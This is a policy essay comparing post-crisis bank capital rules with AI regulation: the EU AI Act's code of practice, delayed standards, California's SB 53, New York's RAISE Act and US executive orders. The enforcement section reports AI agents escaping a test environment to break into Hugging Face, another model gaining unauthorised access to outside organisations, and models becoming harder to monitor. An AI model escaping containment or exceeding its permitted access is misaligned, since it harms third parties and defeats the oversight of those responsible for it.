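American regulators had adopted most of the 2010 agreement by 2013 and could adopt the rest without a new law. They proposed to do so in July 2023. They estimated that this would raise capital requirements by 16% across the affected banks and by about 19% for the largest. The proposal was stricter than the Basel agreement in places. It did not let banks use their own models for credit risk at all, and its risk weights for mortgages were 20 percentage points higher than Basel's.

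Banks campaigned against the 2023 proposal and even ran television advertisements. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, announced a revised plan that would raise capital requirements by 9% for the largest banks and much less for others. The agencies never formally issued it. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, and Michelle Bowman, who had opposed the original proposal, later took over Barr's post.

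In March 2026 the three federal banking agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and jointly issued new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). Officials expected the package, together with changes to stress tests, to lower the largest banks' capital requirements by roughly 5%.

| Step | Estimated change for the largest banks | If the requirement was 100 |
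|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | +19% | 119 |
| September 2024 revision | +9% | 109 |
| March 2026 proposals, with stress test changes | About −5% | 95 |

The estimates use different starting dates and do not cover exactly the same rules, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests that the largest banks would need about a fifth less capital than under the 2023 proposal.

The Federal Reserve has already adopted the stress test changes. It runs these tests each year to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and uses the results to set part of the bank's capital requirement. In September the board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios annually (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The capital rules are not yet final. On 1 December Bowman told Congress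 she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Federal Reserve is also preparing to finish its rules on the extra capital that the largest banks must hold, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

### Delays in the EU and the UK

The Basel Committee originally wanted countries to apply the 2017 agreement from 2022, but delayed this to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU began in January 2025. Its floor started at 50% and reaches 72.5% only in 2030, so the bank in the example would need no extra capital until 2028. Until the end of 2032, the EU also allows a lower weight in the floor calculation for some loans to companies without a credit rating. It has twice postponed the rules on trading risks, to January 2027.

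The UK has postponed its version several times, most recently from January 2026 to January 2027. The Bank of England's regulatory arm said it wanted more clarity about American plans. By 2024 it expected the rules to raise requirements by less than 1% on average.

### Coffee's cycle

The Dodd-Frank Act was the main American law passed in response to the crisis. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that financial regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve", tightening after a crash and weakening as public attention fades.

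The argument depends on banks staying organised for longer than the public. A large bank has billions at stake in a capital rule, so it can afford permanent lobbyists. Millions of savers and taxpayers each have little at stake and rarely organise. A crisis makes them angry enough that politicians can gain by acting for them. The lobbyists remain after the anger passes, and they seldom need the law repealed because they can press regulators to postpone rules, add exemptions or enforce the rules gently.

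Coffee concluded that reformers should pass strong laws while they can, even imperfect ones. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argued that legislators in a crisis act quickly and know little about its causes, so the laws they pass should expire unless renewed after a few years of experience. Coffee objected that this would give the industry its best chance to remove a law just when the public had stopped paying attention.

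Both cases support the first half of the cycle, tightening after a crisis. The move from "name and shame" to a law for rating agencies between May and November 2008 came from the near-collapse of the financial system in those months, since CESR's review of the agencies had not changed enough to explain it. The near-collapse also caused the increase in banks' minimum capital from 2% to 7%.

American bank rules also fit the second half of this pattern well. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for many banks with less than $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed the lighter rules and gentler supervision in its own review. Regulators issued their strictest proposal four months later, then retreated as the failures dropped out of the news. But the retreat also followed an election, and a change of government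 can loosen rules whether or not the public is paying attention. The timing of the 2023 proposal is also imperfect evidence, because regulators were already working to implement the 2017 agreement before the bank failed.

The European delays, by contrast, happened mainly because governments did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American competitors, so uncertainty about the US rules slowed down the UK and the EU. This resembles the free-riding problem among firms that sign a voluntary code, except that the free riders are countries.

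The EU strengthened its law on credit rating agencies in 2011 and 2013 and has not weakened the law's main duties since, so it does not fit the pattern of later loosening. The agencies had less to gain from fighting the law than banks had from fighting capital rules, because they were already doing much of what it required and registration made it harder for new competitors to enter the market. The United States did retreat on one rule for rating agencies, but it did so to keep part of the bond market from freezing, not because attention had faded. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act exposed agencies to lawsuits if borrowers quoted their ratings in certain sales documents, so the agencies refused to let borrowers quote them. Securities regulators suspended the requirement to include ratings in those documents within days of the law's signing, and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

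### Whether the loosening corrected excess

Defenders of the later changes think the first rules went too far, and credit ratings provide some evidence for this. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), found that after the act American agencies gave companies' bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, while investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have protected themselves from blame without becoming more accurate.

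Critics of the 2023 bank capital proposal said that it counted some risks twice. It added a charge for losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, many of which the stress tests already covered. Critics also objected to the risk weights for mortgages. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, argues that the latest proposal would improve banks' returns on home loans and bring them back to a market they had largely left to others. When loans move out of banks, the risk remains, and supervisors may see less of it.

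The objection to the mortgage weights is good because it concerns a specific requirement that was stricter than the international Basel agreement. Lowering those weights to the Basel level would erode the 2023 proposal, but not the agreement or any rule that ever took effect.

Averaging the stress tests is also not clearly a loosening. If a bank's estimated losses are 3% of its risk-weighted assets in one year, 5% in the next and 3% in the third, the two-year average is 4% in both the second and third years. The requirement is lower than it would be without averaging when risk rises and higher when risk falls, and over a long period it averages about the same. The drawback is that capital rises more slowly when a bank becomes riskier.

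These arguments justify particular changes better than they justify a lower total. If regulators had counted a risk twice but thought the total was right, they could have removed the duplication and raised another part of the requirement to match. A 5% cut needs evidence that the total was too high. Federal Reserve economists Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish (2017) estimated that the net benefit of bank capital in the United States is greatest at a level somewhere between 13% and 26% of risk-weighted assets. Large American banks are near the bottom of that range. The estimate depends heavily on how much damage a crisis does, so it isn't conclusive, but it gives little support to the view that requirements were excessive.

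A 5% cut would still leave most of the post-crisis increase in place. Applied to the basic 7% requirement, it would give 6.65%, which is more than three times the minimum before Basel III. So far the bank rules have loosened only a little since the post-crisis tightening, and Coffee's theory does not predict how far they will loosen before the next crisis.

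## The EU's AI code of practice and the standard meant to follow it

The EU tried a voluntary code for credit rating agencies before regulating them, but for AI models it passed the law first. The AI Act, published in July 2024, places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models and lets them follow a voluntary code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts finished the code in July 2025, but by October 2026 the European Commission had not asked anyone to write the standard.

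### What the code and a standard each give a company

General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can perform many different tasks. Article 53 of the Act requires developers to document these models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

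The code turns these broad duties into specific practices, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Under Article 40, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers. A code gives companies less, since Article 55 (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*) lets them rely on it "to demonstrate compliance", and only "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 53 has the same rule for its own duties.

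The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, states that only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity. Article 55 supports this reading, because it mentions the presumption only in connection with standards. Some accounts miss this difference between the code and a harmonised standard, including AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), which credits companies that follow the code with the presumption.

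| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | A presumption that it meets the duties covered | A recognised way to show compliance, which the Commission still judges case by case | Nothing; it must show that its own methods are adequate |
| Official approval | Citation in the Official Journal | Finding of adequacy by the Commission's AI Office and a board of member states, August 2025 | Assessment of each company's methods |
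| Available for general-purpose models in October 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

Signing the code still has practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. The Commission has also said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine for a company that does. But most of these advantages depend on enforcement policy, which the Commission can change, whereas the presumption is in the Act itself.

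The Act is unclear about how a standard would replace the code. Under Recital 117, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only once the AI Office finds it suitable. If the first standard covered only cybersecurity, the presumption would apply only there, but on a literal reading of Article 55, companies could no longer rely on the code for anything else. They could probably still present the code's practices as their own adequate methods, so the gap may matter little, but a partial standard could leave them with less certainty than they have now.

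The idea of a code came from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted lighter rules. In November 2023 they proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of untested binding rules for these models. The final Act includes both binding rules and a code, so a developer that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as one that signs. The code therefore cannot prevent a law in the way that Maxwell and colleagues describe.

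### The safety and security chapter

Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that each company that signs the code must write a safety and security framework, much like those OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The company has to define measurable levels of risk, based on what a model can do, and decide which levels it will accept. Having to do this in advance makes it harder to relax the limits when a profitable model is ready for release.

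The company then applies its framework to each model. It identifies the risks, analyses them and compares the result with the limits it has set. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. The analysis must cover at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
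- harmful manipulation of people

As well as testing the model, the company must estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with some exceptions. The company sends the AI Office a report of the results when it releases the model or shortly afterwards, and publishes a summary. It must also state which kinds of attacker its security can withstand, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on their severity.

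The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, a company must also decide who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work of managing it, who oversees that work and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

These requirements went beyond what companies had promised on their own. An AI Frontiers article found in July 2025 that no company's framework fully covered all four dangers. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's omitted loss of control. Its author had given feedback on the code and supports it, but anyone could check these omissions in the published frameworks.

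The code's main weakness is that it lets companies choose their own risk limits. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The code has no equivalent figure, so a company could accept a high level of risk, measure it carefully and argue that it had done what it promised.

The chapter's drafters expected it to apply to only five to 15 developers at any time. Soder and Prović see a discrepancy between that estimate and the roughly 33 models they report were above the training threshold in mid-2025. The discrepancy is smaller than it looks, because one developer can have several models above the threshold.

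### What changed between the drafts

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The second draft was nearly twice as long as the first, partly because it added performance indicators for each commitment. The final text has no such indicators, only commitments and the measures under them.

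The March draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final text has ten. The experts merged several commitments, so the content did not necessarily shrink by the same proportion. Outside evaluation, for example, lost its own commitment but remained as part of the duty to analyse risks.

Other changes did reduce what the code required:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
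| Whistleblowers | Specific provisions in the code | A reference to the existing EU directive |
| Risks every company must assess | The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Four risks, without those two |
| Summary of training data | A subject that the Act suggested for the code | Moved to a separate template, compulsory for all developers |

The change on whistleblowers probably matters most. Soder and Prović point out that the EU directive is unlikely to protect employees outside Europe, and many of the people who would first notice a safety problem at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic work in the United States. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A US-based employee can therefore report a problem to Brussels but may have no protection under EU law if the company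 retaliates.

The training data summary, by contrast, gained more legal force when it was removed from the voluntary code. The AI Office wrote the template itself, and every developer has to complete it, including those that did not sign the code.

It is hard to establish who pressed for each change. Developers had separate workshops with the experts who drafted the code, while most other participants met them only in large online meetings. The US government also objected to the code, and 46 technology executives asked for a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models. But access to the experts does not prove that companies obtained any particular cut, and the experts may not discuss details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. The companies did not get everything they wanted. The experts did not need consensus and kept measures that many participants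 opposed, and the EU did not grant the pause.

The cuts weakened the drafts but no rule that had been in force. The final code was still more demanding than the frameworks companies had before.

### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed in full. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. The companies removed since April were small firms such as Accexible, which appears on an earlier Commission list, so the decline hardly affects the safety chapter. Only model developers can sign, which is why the list is much shorter than the one for a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. That code had more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

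Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", TechInformed reports. No Chinese company was among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement quoted by Euronews that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

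If Kaplan was right about the scope, signatories had accepted more than the law required. Meta still has to meet the Act's own duties and show by other means that it does. That requirement gives companies a better reason to sign the whole code than platforms had under the disinformation code, which let signatories decline individual measures.

The European Commission accepted in its *General FAQ* that signatories might need time after signing to carry out some measures, such as those on cybersecurity. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

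### Why the standards for high-risk systems were late

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, are associations of national standards bodies. When the Commission requests a standard, the national bodies send experts to a committee, which drafts a text and tries to reach consensus. The national bodies then vote on the draft. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

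People who don't work for companies can also join the committees, but experts usually need an employer who will pay for months of meetings. Soder and Prović add that standards bodies allow limited public input and that their fees can exclude smaller organisations. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI systems.

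The Commission made its first request for standards under the Act in May 2023. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a university place, rather than general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards were due in April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a new one of August 2025.

The order of events was probably part of the reason. The request came 14 months before the EU published the final Act, and the first deadline fell only nine months after publication. Standards made by consensus often take years even when the subject is familiar. Here the committees had to agree on new technical requirements for many different products while legislators were still changing the law.

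The EU eventually postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Rules for systems in listed uses, such as education and the courts, now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The regulation cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

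The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others are still in preparation.

The missing standards delayed the rules for high-risk systems, while the rules for general-purpose models started on time without any standard. The code is probably part of the explanation, because developers could not argue that they lacked guidance on how to comply. With Do Not Track, companies had no agreed text to apply while they waited for a standard. The comparison between the two sets of EU rules is imperfect, though, because the high-risk rules affect far more companies, many of which have much less money for compliance than Google or OpenAI.

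### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Frontiers doubts that such a fine is enough to deter companies whose spending already far exceeds their revenue. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

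The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Two incidents soon became its main concern. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work largely on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

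Both companies had signed the code and voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

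The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and they took place during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks properly, but lawyers have questioned this. The answer may depend on whether the models were meant for sale, because the code requires developers to assess such models at set points during development. In 2025, AI Frontiers noted that the code did not cover models used only inside a company, and called this a crucial gap for loss-of-control risks.

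If the exemption applies, a standard would not help, because a standard, like the code, can only specify how to meet duties already in the Act. Legislators would have to amend the Act.

The Commission also has limited means to check what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The general-purpose rules therefore carry a clear legal duty and a substantial penalty, but outside checking, the remaining part of legal force, is still weak.

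### Whether a standard would be better than the code

A standard would give companies more certainty and might also improve how they manage risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, a general standard for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

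The frameworks were more specific about frontier AI, but often failed to define risk or explain why a company had chosen a particular threshold. The standards had clearer methods, developed over decades in fields such as medical devices, but remained abstract. The code combines features of both:

| | Company frameworks | Existing risk standards | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Yes | No specific ones | Yes, set by each company |
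| Test results linked to likelihood and severity | Often unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Testing by outsiders | Varies | Rarely | Yes, with exceptions |
| Reporting of serious incidents | In some | Not explicitly in the general standards | Within two to 15 days |
| Enough resources for risk management | Mostly unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Normal interval between reviews | The company decides | Five years for ISO standards | At most two years |

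Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two approaches. Their evidence shows that companies could improve their frameworks by learning from existing standards, but it does not show that a new standard would improve on the code, which already contains much of what the frameworks lacked. A standard could still explain thresholds better and set clearer rules about the risk that remains after a company applies its safeguards.

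The most obvious argument against a standard is that it would be slow to write. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the first text took 41 months again, it would arrive in June 2030. The committee could finish sooner by starting from the code, as ETSI did when it turned the British code on connected devices into a European standard in less than two years. But security experts had already agreed that universal default passwords were a bad idea, while AI developers are still working out how to measure loss of control. A standard that fixed today's tests for five years could require companies to keep running tests that no longer detect anything useful.

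Industry influence is a more serious problem. The experts who wrote the code could overrule companies, whereas a standards committee tries to reach consensus. A standard's legal weight would also change what companies want from the negotiations. Governments at Codex fought both strict and lenient limits because either could be used against them in a trade dispute. AI developers would prefer a lenient standard, because following it would take little effort and give them a presumption of conformity. The result could be hardening with erosion, in which companies would have stronger legal protection for doing less than the code now requires.

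The AI Office could prevent this by finding a weak standard unsuitable. It would need to know in detail what the standard left out, and it would probably face pressure to accept a text that had taken years to negotiate. Comparing the draft with the code, measure by measure, would make omissions easier to see.

The Commission can also strengthen the code without a standard. Article 56 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows it to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, a phrase the Act does not define. One plausible reading is that every developer, including Meta, would then have to show compliance by following the code rather than by its own methods. Companies would still not get a presumption of conformity, but the Commission could extend the code to those that had refused to sign, and would not have to renegotiate its content.

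## From company pledges to disclosure laws in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. American rules for frontier AI grew out of promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. California and New York have since written parts of those promises into law. Both states mainly require companies to disclose how they manage severe risks and let the companies decide how much risk to accept.

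### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers
- share information about risks with governments and one another
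- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect, though nobody had yet drafted those regulations.

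In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, and a few more joined later. The original 16 included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that point.

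The Seoul text was more ambitious than the White House list because it included a promise to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, and neither text set a penalty for breaking a commitment.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

The White House did not set up any way to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point for an indicator only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

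| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| All 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The first signatories had slightly longer to publish evidence, but the researchers think it more likely that they scored higher because their business already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score partly measures how little a company had to change.

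The weakest area was the protection of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which cannot be right. Only five companies scored anything, and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%.)

The 11 companies may still have protected their weights. They had promised to protect them, not to publish how, and some secrecy is sensible. The pledge also made little sense for signatories that mostly use other companies' models. However, at least one company had published evidence on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have published something. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated content, may overstate what companies did, because those that generated no audio or images got the points automatically.

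Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. For most of the commitments on the list, then, the public could not tell whether a company had broken its promise or had kept it without saying so. A disclosure law addresses that problem, although California's legislature first tried something stronger.

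### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to put safeguards in place before training, including a way to shut the whole system down, and to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance.

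The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected in his veto message that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict rules on large ones even for basic uses. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended disclosure and incident reporting. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed some of that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

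The legislature also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the cuts and says they were made to address opponents' concerns.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of unsafe models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
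| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can update the law's scope | A new state board | The attorney general | Only the legislature, with yearly advice |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Kept by the developer, with redacted records public | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
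| Protected whistleblowers | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

The cut in the penalty looks even larger beside SB 1047. Under that bill, the developer of the cheapest covered model could have been fined about $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat, and the fines would have risen in proportion to the model's cost. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company with full duties under SB 53, while the EU can fine a developer 3% of its yearly revenue.

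Some of the cuts are easy to defend. Small companies have less money for paperwork, and a public account of how a company's internal models might evade its controls could help an attacker. The loss of audits is harder to justify, because California officials now depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. The veto is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which still singles out the largest models and covers fewer companies than SB 1047 would have. Newsom's complaint about size applies to SB 53 at least as well, but he accepted the same approach once the duties were lighter.

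Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes. Anthropic already published a framework, so a law requiring one would place little extra burden on it.

New York's RAISE Act was similarly scaled back. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreed changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

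### What the two laws require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, protect unreleased weights, use outside assessors and handle risks from models they use internally. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

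The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

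New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law, and requires much the same of developers. It sets a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, so New York will have somewhat more outside checking than California.

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A court would therefore enforce the company's own framework. In the first public accusation under SB 53, in February 2026, an AI watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

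This design gives a careful company a reason to promise less, because a more detailed framework creates more ways to break the law. A developer may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can instead write a separate document for legal compliance, as Anthropic has done.

### Which Seoul promises became law

The last column of this table compares only what each text asks for. Every promise that survived also gained legal force.

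| Seoul promise | In SB 53 and RAISE | Ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish it, review it yearly, and explain important changes | Strengthened |
| Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Describe how assessments inform decisions on release and internal use; nothing specific on training | Weakened |
| Set thresholds at which risks become intolerable | Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, without calling any risk intolerable | Weakened |
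| Say how safeguards, including security for unreleased weights, will limit the risks | Describe safeguards and security for unreleased weights | Carried over |
| Do not develop or release a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Keep investing in better ways to assess and reduce risks | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Assign responsibility and enough resources | Describe internal governance; nothing on resources | Weakened |
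| Tell the public how the company is keeping these promises | Publish a report for each new model, and make no false statements | Strengthened |
| Share more detail with governments, where appropriate | Report incidents by a fixed deadline; in California, also send regular summaries of risks from internal use | Strengthened |
| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Describe the use of outside assessors | Carried over |

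All three strengthened promises concern information, while those that weakened or disappeared were mostly about company actions, above all the promise to stop. Whistleblower protection is new, since the Seoul text had none.

A company whose framework still includes a promise to stop is now legally bound to honour it, which was not true in 2024. The laws may therefore have made strict frameworks more binding without making them less ambitious. But they also allow a developer that would rather not be bound to leave such a promise out of its framework.

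The laws also cover a different set of companies than the Seoul commitments. They apply to large developers that never signed, but their main duties don't apply to smaller signatories, and they affect a foreign signatory only if it falls under the two states' jurisdiction.

### A voluntary federal review

President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on the first day of his new term, in January 2025, although nobody formally withdrew the companies' White House pledges. His administration then relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. In May 2026 Trump backed away from an order on reviewing new models because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), but he signed one on 2 June.

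Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and early access lets the partners strengthen their defences before the model is widely available. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme.

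The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models. It sets a maximum length for the review but no minimum, and it covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

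The order is more specific than the White House pledge to share information and brings in agencies with far more expertise in hacking, but it is no more legally binding. A company that refuses breaks no rule, and a president can cancel the order at will.

Companies may have reasons to take part anyway. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that fears such an order might well prefer a month of voluntary review, much as firms accept a voluntary code to avoid legislation. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that participation could become an industry norm.

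### Efforts to override state law

The administration has been less tolerant of state rules. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Taft explains that the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

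An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill, released at the start of June 2026, that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. The Congressional Research Service mentions a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, probably the same bill, which would cover transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models.

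Whether such a bill would strengthen or weaken safety depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with compulsory testing would require more than SB 53 does. One that repeated SB 53's disclosure duties would extend them nationwide with little added burden. The danger is a bill that overrides the state laws and requires less than they do, which is what privacy advocates feared when they opposed a federal privacy law in 2015.

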